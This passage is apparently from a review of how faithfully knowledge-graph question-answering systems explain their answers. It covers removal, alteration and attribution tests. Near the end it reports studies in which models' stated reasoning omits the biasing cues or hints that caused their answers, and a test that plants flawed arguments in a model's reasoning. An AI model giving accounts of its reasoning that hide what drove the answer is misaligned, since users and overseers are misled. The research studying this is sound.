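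When Zhai and colleagues removed a tenth of the features, accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed fairly steady for the original QA-GNN but fell by around 10% for the newly trained version. The two versions of GreaseLM differed in a similar way. Both newly trained models lost accuracy faster when the highest-weighted nodes were removed first than when nodes were removed at random.

The contrast with the original models shows that the new training made the answers depend much more on the graph encoder. This is better evidence than the fidelity scores because it comes from removing part of the graph and observing the effect. The comparison with random removal also indicates that the attention weights contain some information about which nodes the model needs. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are more faithful and more plausible. The claim about plausibility doesn't follow,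 because no person rated the explanations, and they list user studies as future work.

Still, a model that depends on a node does not necessarily use a particular fact connected to it. Removing the "waterfall" node from the last layer also deletes everything the node has picked up from other nodes, and perhaps from the question and option. The resulting loss of accuracy could therefore mean that the model relied on the triple that places waterfalls on rivers, or only on other information in the node.

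## Putting graph paths in the prompt

A pipeline puts its graph facts in the prompt, so an experimenter can read exactly which facts the model received, edit them and ask the question again. The experimenter doesn't have to cut connections inside a network, which Zhai and colleagues did with combined models.

### From question to path to answer

*Reasoning on Graphs*, Think-on-Graph and graph-constrained reasoning can all search Freebase, a general knowledge graph with about 88 million entities and 126 million triples. They divide the work between the search and the language model differently.

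One example question in *Reasoning on Graphs* is which stadium was home to the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series. To answer it, the system has to follow two links, one from the World Series to the team and one from the team to its stadium.

The system begins by writing a plan. A Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on Freebase questions, reads the question and writes three sequences of relations that might lead to the answer. These plans contain no teams or stadiums. A search program then starts at the node "1946 World Series" and follows the relations through the graph. Here it found two paths:

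- 1946 World Series → championships → St. Louis Cardinals → arena_stadium → Busch Stadium
- 1946 World Series → championships → St. Louis Cardinals → arena_stadium → Roger Dean Stadium

Finally, the language model reads the question and the paths and writes an answer. It correctly chose Busch Stadium and gave the path that ends there as its reason.

Every triple in this explanation is in the graph. But the path to Roger Dean Stadium has the same relations in the same order, so the paths alone give no reason to prefer Busch Stadium. The model may have used what it learned in training about where the Cardinals play, or taken the first path on the list. Its explanation leaves out this choice, which decided the answer.

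In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the language model controls the search. At each step, it scores the relations that lead away from the current entities and keeps the best three, then does the same with the entities they lead to. It also judges whether it has enough information to answer. If it still doesn't after three steps, it answers from memory without using the graph.

A model can also reach a correct answer by supplying part of it from memory. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question is about the majority party in the country whose capital is Canberra. The graph had no triple for the majority party, but the model found that Anthony Albanese was Australia's prime minister and supplied his party from memory. The path is part of the explanation, but it doesn't include the last step, from Albanese to his party.

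Sun and colleagues argue that visible paths let users correct the graph. In their example, the system traces its wrong answer about a baseball team's spring training stadium to an outdated triple, and the user can ask the language model to correct that triple. But correcting a triple corrects the answer only if the model relied on it.

Graph-constrained reasoning, the method of Luo and colleagues, controls what the small model can write. A program first collects all the paths of up to two links from the entities in the question. It stores them in a prefix tree, a structure that shows which words can follow any given beginning. The probability of a path *w* for a question *q* is then

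P(w | q) = Π_i P(w_i | q, w_1 … w_i−1) · C(w_i | w_1 … w_i−1)

Here w_i is the *i*-th token (a word or part of a word), the first factor is the model's usual probability for it, and Π_i multiplies the results for all the tokens. *C* is 1 if the token continues a stored path and 0 otherwise. Once the model has generated the path as far as JaMarcus Russell's place of birth, *C* is 1 for "Mobile" and 0 for "Tampa", whatever probability the model gives "Tampa".

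The constraint applies only to the path, not to the small model's tentative answers or the larger model's final answer.

### Why a real path can be a poor explanation

These designs make the explanation faithful to the graph, and graph-constrained reasoning does so completely. They don't establish that the path produced the answer, or even that it is a good reason for it. When asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, Luo and colleagues' system went from Ferguson to his child Thomas, and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Both triples are in the graph and the answer is correct, but having a child with someone does not make that person one's wife, so the answer had to depend on something besides the path.

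Such paths probably result from the training. Both *Reasoning on Graphs* and graph-constrained reasoning train models on the shortest paths between the entities in a question and its answer. A shortest path connects these entities in the graph, but the connection may have little to do with the question.

When Luo and colleagues removed the larger model and used the tentative answers directly, the share of given answers that were correct fell from 80% to 58% on WebQSP, a set of questions with answers in Freebase. So the larger model must have been rejecting many wrong answers, each of which came with a path that exists in the graph. The paths don't show how it told the right answers from the wrong ones.

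The paths help on some questions. GPT-4o-mini found a correct answer to 63.8% of WebQSP questions on its own and 92.2% with graph-constrained reasoning. But on CommonsenseQA its accuracy rose only from 91% to 94%, so it could have given nearly all of its correct answers without any path.

### Taking the answer path away

Canedo tested which facts in a prompt affect the answer. The study used 125 questions about Wikidata, another large general knowledge graph. Of these, 82 came from LC-QuAD 2.0 and need one or two links to answer, and 43 came from QALD-10 and need at least three. Both test sets include a database query that finds each question's answer, and Canedo used these queries to identify the answer path. The standard prompt had 50 triples, which mixed the path with other true facts about nearby entities. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini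 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Canedo scored answers with F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of the words in the answer that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of the correct words that the answer includes:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Busch Stadium" and a model writes "Busch Stadium, Missouri", two of the model's three words are correct, so precision is 0.67. The model's answer includes both required words, so recall is 1. Together these give an F1 of 0.8. F1 ranges from 0 for an answer with no correct words to 1 for a perfect answer.

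In one experiment, Canedo kept the answer path and replaced the other triples with facts from an unrelated question. When all of them were replaced, F1 went from 0.579 to 0.583, a change of 0.003 before rounding. Even on the 48 questions that the models could not answer at all without a graph, F1 changed by only 0.015. The models could evidently find the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The experiment covered four of the six models, and because answer paths averaged 23 triples, the replacements filled only about half of the prompt.

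Canedo then replaced the whole subgraph with one from another question, which removed the answer path. Canedo ran this test on all six models, using two prompts. The strict prompt told them to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the triples they used. The permissive prompt invited them to use their own knowledge as well.

| Facts in the prompt | F1, strict prompt | F1, permissive prompt |
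|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | – |

Since replacing the off-path triples had almost no effect, most of this loss probably comes from the missing path. This result is much clearer than the one Raman and colleagues got when they corrupted the graphs of combined models. But it doesn't show which triples on the path mattered, because that would require removing them one at a time.

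The 0.231 in the permissive column came almost entirely from memory. With the wrong subgraph, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions they could not.

The strict prompt hides much of what the models can answer from memory. When Canedo gave them no facts, they scored 0.299 if told to answer to the best of their knowledge, but only 0.035 if the strict prompt told them to use only the provided facts.

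In the strict column, some of the rise from 0.035 to 0.579 may therefore come from answers the model had already memorized. The instruction may have kept the model from giving those answers until the prompt included facts that supported them. If the path only determines whether the model gives a memorized answer, the rise doesn't show that nearly every correct answer came from the graph. Wallat and colleagues' example of a model that has already memorized the capital of Germany raises the same problem.

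However, memory cannot account for all of the answers. On LC-QuAD, the models scored 0.710 with the correct subgraph and 0.231 from memory, so much of their answers must have come from the facts in the subgraph. On QALD-10, they scored higher from memory (0.427) than with the graph (0.270). Only 16 of the 43 QALD-10 subgraphs contained the full answer. For example, the subgraph for a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried had facts about Alexander von Humboldt and the racing driver Jenson Button.

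Canedo also retracted an earlier finding that graph facts make answers worse on questions that need three or four links. That comparison used the strict prompt when the models had facts and a free prompt when they had none, so it mixed the effects of the facts and the prompt. With the strict prompt in both runs, the facts raised F1 by 0.268 on three-link questions and by 0.147 on four-link questions. There were only 12 four-link questions, and the gain on those could be due to chance.

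It is still unknown whether the strict instruction makes answers worse when the facts are correct. The strict prompt requires a fixed answer format and the permissive one doesn't, and Canedo's scoring program handles the two formats differently. Depending on one setting in that program, the strict prompt either lowers F1 by 0.045 or raises it by 0.039. The two columns of the table therefore don't reliably show which prompt works better.

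*Reasoning on Graphs* includes a rougher version of the removal test, with F1 computed over whole answers and reported out of 100. On WebQSP, the system scored 70.8 with its own paths, 49.7 with no paths and 35.2 with random ones. The random paths must have led the model away from answers it would otherwise have given, so it was using them. On Complex WebQuestions, a set of harder questions, the system scored 37.6 with random paths and 33.8 with no paths, although the paper describes random plans as worse than none.

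### Altering the facts

Changing a fact in the prompt shows whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. If the prompt correctly says that the Cardinals play at Busch Stadium, the model will answer "Busch Stadium" either way. If someone changes the stadium in the prompt to Fenway Park, a model that uses the prompt will answer "Fenway Park", while one that relies on memory will still answer "Busch Stadium".

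In a 2026 master's thesis from Milan, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro applied this test to all three systems. Dell'Oro replaced the correct answers to 1,462 WebQSP questions wherever they appeared in the graph, with four versions of each replacement. For most answers, a language model wrote a slight, a significant and a comical alteration, and the fourth version was a meaningless string of eight characters. In the instructions for altering names, "Benjamin Franklin" becomes "Thomas Washington", "Yi Zhou" and "Benjamjam Franklerford". Dell'Oro changed years and other numbers by fixed amounts.

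Dell'Oro called an answer adherent if it matched the altered fact, resistant if it matched the original one, and incorrect if it matched neither. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, answered all the questions, while the full GPT-4.1 answered only 86 because of the cost. These are the percentages of adherent, resistant and incorrect answers, in that order:

| System and alteration | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1 |
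|---|---|---|
| Graph-constrained reasoning, slight | 64 / 10 / 26 | 60 / 13 / 27 |
| Graph-constrained reasoning, significant | 52 / 11 / 37 | 57 / 8 / 35 |
| Graph-constrained reasoning, comical | 63 / 10 / 27 | 62 / 14 / 24 |
| Graph-constrained reasoning, meaningless | 24 / 21 / 55 | 41 / 17 / 42 |
| *Reasoning on Graphs*, slight | 50 / 21 / 30 | 42 / 30 / 28 |
| *Reasoning on Graphs*, significant | 39 / 20 / 41 | 40 / 31 / 29 |
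| *Reasoning on Graphs*, comical | 42 / 25 / 33 | 42 / 30 / 28 |
| *Reasoning on Graphs*, meaningless | 7 / 35 / 58 | 14 / 57 / 29 |

The adherent answers are good evidence that the model took a name from the prompt, since "Benjamjam Franklerford" could hardly have come from memory. The resistant answers are equally good evidence that the model answered from memory, despite instructions in the prompt to rely solely on the paths and a warning that the answer might look wrong or make no sense.

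Some answers may have been resistant only because the system failed to find a useful path. To rule these out, Dell'Oro looked separately at questions that GPT-4.1-nano could answer without a graph and for which the prompt contained a correct path to the altered answer. Excluding the meaningless strings, the model was resistant on 11% to 13% of these questions with graph-constrained reasoning and on 24% to 31% with *Reasoning on Graphs*. The retrieved path would have been an unfaithful explanation of these resistant answers.

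These percentages don't directly measure how often a model relies on memory when the facts are true. An odd name may cause the model to answer from memory instead of the prompt, and a true fact wouldn't have that effect. The drop in adherence for meaningless strings suggests that plausibility matters. With *Reasoning on Graphs*, the plans contain only relations, so the alterations cannot have affected them, and the drop must come from the model that writes the final answer.

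The incorrect answers are harder to interpret. With graph-constrained reasoning, GPT-4.1-nano was wrong on 13% of the questions when the graph was unaltered and on 37% after significant alterations. A significant alteration can replace the answer with something from a different domain, so the model may have chosen another entity on the paths because it fit the question better.

Graph-constrained reasoning produced more answers that adhered to the paths than *Reasoning on Graphs* did in every altered comparison, but this may not be due to the constraint. It supplied ten paths per question, and its prompt ended with the instruction to rely on them. The prompt for *Reasoning on Graphs* put the same instruction before the paths. A fair comparison would put the instruction in the same place in both prompts.

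The Think-on-Graph results are of little use. With GPT-4.1-nano, the method found no path for about 77% of the questions. When it found one in the unaltered graph, only 29% of its answers were correct, whereas Sun and colleagues reported 76.2% on WebQSP with ChatGPT. The low score probably reflects a problem with the set-up. Think-on-Graph also prompts the model to use its own knowledge along with the triples, so an answer that stays the same when the graph is altered doesn't violate its instructions.

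An answer that adheres to the path is still limited evidence about reasoning, because Dell'Oro altered only the answer at the end of each path. A model given a path from the World Series to the Cardinals to Fenway Park could copy the last name without considering the team. Testing whether it followed both steps would require changing the team and checking whether the model then answers with the new team's stadium.

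### Scoring the path as well as the answer

Another approach is to check the stated path separately from the answer. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) did this for models that wrote out their reasoning step by step without being given graph facts. For each step, a program looked for the most similar triple in Freebase. The reasoning passed if every step had a close enough match, each step began where the previous one ended, and the path led from the question to the correct answer.

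ChatGPT scored 49.9 out of 100 for its answers to Complex WebQuestions and 37.1 for its reasoning. On GrailQA, another set of Freebase questions, it scored 23.7 for answers and 4.2 for reasoning. Across six models, the average gap was about 16 points on both sets. Reasoning could pass only if its answer was correct, so the gap roughly measures how often models answered correctly without a valid path.

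Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with model size, perhaps because larger models know more answers directly. The results on GrailQA fit that conclusion, but on Complex WebQuestions ChatGPT had the second-smallest gap. The models are also from 2023 and far weaker than current ones.

If a model answers correctly but its path leads to a different answer, that is good evidence that the path is not the explanation. For example, JaMarcus Russell's supposed birth in Tampa cannot be why a model answered "Mobile". But a path can also fail the check because Freebase lacks a true fact or because the model took an unusual route. Two experts who reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's responses mostly agreed with the checking program, but it had rejected some reasoning they considered valid.

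If the path is correct but the answer is wrong, the model was given or had written the facts it needed but didn't use them properly. In Dell'Oro's test with the unaltered graph, GPT-4.1-nano gave 195 wrong answers with graph-constrained reasoning, and for 70% of them the prompt contained at least one correct path. Some of these answers may have been right. Dell'Oro reviewed 100 answers that the models had given without a graph and that had been marked wrong, and 44 were correct but missing from the answer key.

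An explanation may still be faithful when both the path and the answer are wrong. Without the constraint, Luo and colleagues' small model generated a false path from Niall Ferguson through a child to Alyssa Mastromonaco and gave Mastromonaco as Ferguson's wife. The false path may well be why it gave that answer. When both the path and the answer are right, we can't tell from the scores whether the answer came from the path or from what the model had learned in training.

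Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, removed part of this uncertainty by using the end of the path as the answer. At each step, a small language model chose an available link or stopped, and a program followed each chosen link through the graph. The model never wrote its own answer, so the path led to the answer by design, but the model's reasons for choosing each link remained unexplained.

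They compared each path with a reference path using edit distance, the smallest number of links to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. For the World Series question, a path that stopped at the Cardinals would have a distance of 1 because it is missing one link.

On a small graph of family relationships, Ministral 3 8B gave the most correct answers (94.1%), but Gemma 4 E4B followed the reference paths most closely, with an average distance of 0.158 compared with Ministral's 0.208. The difference in accuracy was only three of the 101 questions. A larger test, with 1,504 questions, gives better evidence that accuracy and path distance don't always improve together. When the prompt included a solved example, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 25.7% to 35.1%, but its average distance got slightly worse, from 2.170 to 2.227.

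A model could still recall the answer from memory in this set-up and choose links that lead towards it. Hernandez and colleagues compared the models with a program that knew the answer and took the shortest path to it. On the larger test, the program's average distance from the reference paths was 1.670, while Ministral 3's was 0.362. Ministral 3 was therefore probably following the relations in the question, because if it had only been heading for an answer it knew, its paths should have been more like the program's.

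The same uncertainty arose when Hernandez and colleagues let three of the models search in the style of Think-on-Graph and write their own answers. When the search kept only one path at a time, Qwen3 8B's path ended at a correct answer for 54.7% of the questions, but its written answer was correct for 70.0%. So on at least 15% of the questions, the model wrote a correct answer even though its path did not end at one. It may have picked an entity from earlier on the path or answered from memory. Altering the facts on the path would help show which.

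## Removing graph facts one at a time

Canedo's experiments showed that models need the answer path as a whole, but didn't show which of its facts they need. KGRAG-Ex, XGRAG and KG-SMILE look for the influential facts by removing parts of the graph, rerunning the same question and comparing the answers. They don't need a model's internal numbers, so they could also work on closed models such as GPT-4.

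### How XGRAG scores a part of the graph

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, explain answers to questions about stories and factual articles. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model builds a knowledge graph from the document in advance, and the system retrieves a subgraph for the question.
2. The system merges nodes with nearly the same name, such as "Gold Watch" and "The Watch".
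3. The model answers the question from the merged subgraph.
4. The system removes one node with all its links, or a single link, and the model answers again. It repeats this for every node or link in the subgraph.
5. The system compares each new answer with the original one.

The importance of a part *p* is

Imp(p) = 1 − sim(a_0, a_p)

where a_0 is the original answer, a_p is the answer without *p*, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two texts. If removing one node gives an answer with a similarity of 0.4 to the original, that node's importance is 0.6. If removing another gives 0.9, its importance is 0.1. The system then divides every score by the largest one, so the two nodes end up with 1 and about 0.17.

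This division has the same problem as the softmax in XplainLLM. If each removal changes the wording at most slightly, the largest importance might be only 0.02, but the division still turns it into 1. Similarity can also stay high when the meaning changes, as with "gold watch" and "silver watch". To reduce differences in wording, Li and colleagues asked for short answers in a consistent style and set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0.

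In one example, the model answered "Gold watch" when asked what material Della's gift to Jim is made of in O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi". Of the 21 nodes, "Della" scored highest and "Gold Watch" second highest, because removing either one changed the answer. Li and colleagues treat "Gold watch" as correct, but in the story Della buys a platinum chain for a gold watch Jim already owns. The explanation may still be faithful, and it would give a developer a good idea of where the mistake came from.

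### How KGRAG-Ex and KG-SMILE differ

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice medical questions. Its system finds the shortest paths between the medical terms in a question and turns them into text, which also guides a search for documents. It then removes a node, a link or a whole triple from a path. A removal counts as influential if the model picks a different option, so no similarity formula is needed.

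One question is about a baby whose lungs are underdeveloped because there was too little fluid in the womb. The model has to classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The retrieved path connects the two conditions through a third, persistent high blood pressure in the newborn's lungs, and the model chose "an association". When Balanos and colleagues removed the node for high blood pressure, the model switched to "a sequence". It also switched when they removed only the relation between that node and the lack of fluid. But when they removed the entire triple containing that relation, the model still chose "an association".

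Oddly, removing less changed the answer while removing more did not. Perhaps the gap in the text caused the change, rather than the missing fact. The removals also seem to have corrected the answer, since doctors call this condition the Potter sequence. The explanation for users presents the high blood pressure as the most important condition for answering the question, so they would not learn that it may have led the model to the wrong answer.

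Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, remove random groups of triples. They do this 20 times, measure how similar each new answer is to the original, and fit a formula to the results. Without its weights, the formula is

S = β_0 + β_1 P_1 + β_2 P_2 + … + β_k P_k

*S* is the similarity between a run's answer and the original answer, and P_i can be read as 1 if part *i* of the graph was present in that run and 0 if it was missing. A large β_i then means that the answer stays closer to the original when part *i* is present.

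Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues report high fidelity because the formula reproduces the runs with an average squared error of around 10⁻³⁰, which is no more than rounding error. A fit this exact usually means that the formula had at least as many adjustable numbers as there were different runs, and would therefore fit random answers equally well. A better test would be whether the formula predicts the results of removals it was not fitted to.

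### What counted as a correct explanation

None of the three evaluations could score the explanations directly, because that requires knowing which facts the model used. Balanos and colleagues compared the types of removal but did not score their explanations. Removing a triple had the most effect in 57 of 128 examples from one medical test set and 23 of 37 from another, which is unsurprising because it also removes the most text. Their method needed about 20 model calls per question, compared with more than 60 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes words or sentences from retrieved text.

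Li and colleagues treated the parts of the graph whose text resembles the model's answer as the correct explanation. Resemblance is a poor guide to what the model used. In the World Series question, the model needs the node "St. Louis Cardinals", which doesn't look much like the answer, "Busch Stadium". A triple that mentions Busch Stadium would count as correct even if the model didn't use it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on similarity may introduce bias.

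By this standard, they compared XGRAG with RAG-Ex on 13 stories and articles:

| Method and what it removes | F1 | Mean reciprocal rank | Precision in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex, words | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| RAG-Ex, sentences | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| XGRAG, nodes | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| XGRAG, links | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

F1 here measures how well the parts marked as important match those counted as correct. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the part most similar to the answer comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. In the "Gift of the Magi" example, XGRAG would score only ½ if "Gold Watch" were the node most similar to the answer, even if the model did depend more on "Della".

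Li and colleagues report a 14.81% improvement, which is the rise in F1 from 0.54 to 0.62. They also say XGRAG beats RAG-Ex on every measure at both levels of detail, but removing links gave lower precision in the top 10% than removing sentences did. Across five small language models, F1 for node removal on "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" ranged from 0.44 to 0.71.

Li and colleagues also checked whether nodes with high importance scores were central in the graph, for example whether they had many links. They found mostly strong correlations, but they included only statistically significant ones. In a graph of 21 nodes, a rank correlation must reach about 0.43 to be significant, so this filter would exclude every correlation they class as weak (0.4 or less).

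Even a reliable correlation with centrality would not be evidence of faithfulness. Removing a node also removes its links, so removing a well-connected node deletes more of the prompt. A model that only counted links would probably produce the same correlation. Balanos and colleagues found a different pattern, in which the most and least connected nodes on a path mattered most. But their paths can be very short, and on a path with three nodes, two are always the most and least connected.

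Agreement with a text-based explainer would be only slightly better evidence. RAG-Ex and XGRAG both remove something and compare the answers, so they could agree because they miss the same things. Li and colleagues show that XGRAG scores higher than RAG-Ex, but not that the two agree.

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on ten questions about diabetes, with the critical nodes for each question marked in advance. The average AUC, which is the chance that a marked node ranks above an unmarked one, was 0.878 at temperature 0 and 0.744 at temperature 1. Random scores would give 0.5. This shows that the method often finds nodes relevant to the question, but it doesn't show that the model used them.

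They measure faithfulness as the correlation between these AUC scores and GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on outside benchmarks. This measure has the same flaw as XplainLLM's debugger-score, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful. The reported values also conflict. For temperature 1, the correlation is 0.070 in the text and 0.846 in the table.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two widely used measures don't require a list of correct facts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define them for words that an explanation picks out of a text, but they work equally well for triples:

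comprehensiveness = P(answer | all facts) − P(answer | all facts except the cited ones)

sufficiency = P(answer | all facts) − P(answer | only the cited facts)

Suppose a model gives "waterfall" a probability of 0.80 with the whole subgraph, 0.30 without the cited triples and 0.75 with only the cited triples. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50, so removing the cited triples made a large difference. Sufficiency is 0.05, which is good because a low value means the cited triples support the answer almost as well as the whole subgraph. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that the model became more confident without the facts cited to explain its answer.

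Other papers reverse the signs or use different quantities. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of explanations on biological graphs, notes that no equation is universally accepted and that the results also depend on what replaces the removed parts.

DeYoung and colleagues applied both measures to CoS-E, a set of explanations for CommonsenseQA in which people highlighted the important words in each question. The researchers ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient (how sensitive the output is to each word), with LIME, and at random. LIME removes words at random and fits a simple formula to the results, much as KG-SMILE does with triples.

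| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| Gradient | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |

LIME agreed with people less than a random ranking did, but it was clearly the best on the other two measures. This is a reason to be wary of judging faithfulness by human highlights or KG-SMILE's marked nodes. LIME did have an advantage, since it finds important words by removing words, which is also how the measures work. Attention, the basis of XplainLLM's reason-elements, was hardly better than random, though in a different kind of network. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

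### When either of two paths is enough

Removing one fact at a time underestimates a fact's importance when the prompt contains the same information twice. A graph might, for example, record both that Anna is Ben's mother and that Ben is Anna's son. If either fact is enough to answer a question, removing one changes nothing, so each scores zero even though the model needs at least one of them.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging what a fact adds over every order in which the facts could be added. Let *v* be 1 if the model gives its original answer with a certain set of facts and 0 if it doesn't. For two paths, A and B, the Shapley value of A is

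φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

If either path is enough, this gives ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½. Path B also gets ½, so the two share the credit. But they also get ½ each if the model needs both:

| | Either path is enough | Both paths are needed |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0 | 0 |
| v(A) | 1 | 0 |
| v(B) | 1 | 0 |
| v(A and B) | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |

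The Shapley value shows that a path matters but not whether the model could do without it. Removing one path at a time does show this, but it can miss paths that matter, so it makes sense to report both.

Removing facts one at a time takes one run per fact plus the original run, as *Jevidence* (2026) notes for pieces of a document. Exact Shapley values are much harder to compute because they require a run for every combination of facts, which is more than a quadrillion runs for the 50 triples in Canedo's standard prompt. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore considers the exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents.

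KG-SMILE's alternative, removing random groups of triples, takes less computation. If its runs covered all four combinations of keeping or removing A and B equally often and with equal weight, its formula would also give each path ½ when either is enough. But with only 20 runs and many triples, it may rarely remove both paths together. XGRAG's merging step removes some duplication between nodes, but two different paths to the same answer would remain.

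Redundancy can affect many results. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied long documents that repeat facts. For 41% to 56% of the items in one test, the answer stayed the same when the experimenters hid only the passage marked as evidence, but changed when they hid every copy of the fact.

### When the model already knows the answer

The model may also have memorized the fact, and an experimenter can't delete that copy. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 whatever facts are in the prompt. Comprehensiveness is then 0 for any set of triples, which suggests that the model didn't need them. Sufficiency is also 0, which is a perfect score, but irrelevant triples would score just as well. Running the model without any facts would reveal the problem. XGRAG's tests could easily have this problem, since "Goldilocks" probably appears many times in language models' training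 data.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) measured how well removing passages shows whether a claim came from the prompt or from the model's memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, and removing all the passages scored between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite, which fits a simple formula to 64 random removals, scored 0.507 on the one model tested, so removing random groups of passages does not solve this problem.

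*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends removal to label the source of each part of an answer. It attributes a part to the prompt if the matching passage has at least an equal share of the total removal effect. But shares can mislead when the total is tiny. If there are four passages, and removing the matching one has an effect of 0.001 while removing the others has none, the matching passage has the whole share and the label is "prompt", even though the passage barely affected the answer.

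Replacing a fact with a false one, as Dell'Oro did, separates the two sources better.

### When answers vary between runs

An answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. If a model gives a different answer on 10% of runs with the same prompt, the answer will change by chance in about two of 20 removals. In the example of the baby's lungs, Balanos and colleagues' system named the high blood pressure as most influential because removing it had changed the answer twice. They don't report asking the question repeatedly with the path intact, so those changes could also be due to chance.

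Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this variation, but a small, irrelevant edit can still change the answer when the model's top answers have nearly equal probabilities. It is therefore useful to compare the effect of removing a fact with the effect of removing something irrelevant of the same size. In *One Fact, Many Places*, hiding random areas as large as the evidence changed 3.7% to 10.1% of answers.

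Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues tested stability by adding one triple to the graph and measuring how much the old and new explanations overlapped. They conclude that explanations are more stable at temperature 0. Nine of the ten explanations were unchanged there, compared with five at temperature 1. But the tenth had an overlap of only 0.10, which lowered the average to 0.91, the same as at temperature 1. This test doesn't establish faithfulness, because a stable explanation could be consistently unfaithful.

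### Following influence through the model's own text

If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a fact may affect the answer only through a sentence in that reasoning. In the World Series question, the model might use a triple to write "The Cardinals won" and then rely on that sentence to name the stadium. A method that measures only the direct effect of each triple on the final sentence would miss this indirect effect.

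Walker and Ewetz trace these indirect effects in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025). For each sentence the model writes, they measure the influence of every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or the model. One way is to blank out the earlier sentence and see how much less likely the later one becomes. They set negative influences to zero, scale the rest to add up to 1, and multiply the influences along each route back to the prompt.

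Suppose the answer depends on the sentence "The Cardinals won" with weight 0.7 and directly on the stadium triple with weight 0.3. Suppose also that this sentence depends on the World Series triple with weight 0.8 and on the stadium triple with weight 0.2. The World Series triple then gets a total weight of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the stadium triple gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

Walker and Ewetz tested the method on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and checked whether each necessary sentence got roughly its fair share of the influence. Their method beat direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. They also deleted prompt sentences in order of estimated influence. The original output became unlikely sooner with their ranking in all 80 comparisons in the main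 results, which cover maths problems, multi-step questions and a fact-repetition task.

The deletion results are the better evidence of faithfulness, because they depend on what the model does, not on which sentences a person would need. But the method has the same weaknesses as the technique used to measure the individual influences. If two triples contain the same fact, blanking out one may show no effect even if the answer depends on that fact. Scaling the influences to add up to 1 also hides cases where the prompt hardly mattered, and setting negative ones to zero hides facts that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz describe the method as a way of tracing influence through the text, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

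## Changing a stated fact and asking the model again

A language model can also explain its own answer, with step-by-step reasoning before it or a justification after it. An experimenter can test these explanations much as they would test triples in a prompt, by changing something and running the model again.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave early reason to doubt models' stated reasoning. They added biasing cues to prompts, such as a suggested wrong answer. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), the cues could change a model's answers without any matching change in its stated reasoning.

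Newer models' explanations still leave out such cues. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked two Qwen models to explain answers that a cue had caused. When the cue was the user's opinion about whether someone had behaved badly, Qwen3-8B's explanations mentioned it 1% of the time and those of the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did. When the cue was a hint on an exam question, the rates were 9% for Qwen3-8B and 38% for Qwen3.5-397B.

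A model may leave a cue out of its explanation because it didn't recognise the cue, as Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) point out in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. An omission therefore doesn't prove that the model is hiding something, though the explanation would still leave out what caused the answer.

### Planting a flawed argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do set two conditions for faithful reasoning. The first, stance consistency, requires that the reasoning, any further explanation and the answer all support the same option, or that any change of position comes with a statement of what was wrong before. The second, causal influence, requires that different reasoning leads to a different result.

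They run the model twice on each question. In the second run, they place a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's own thinking, and the model continues from there. The score is

RF = χ(first run) × χ(second run) × κ

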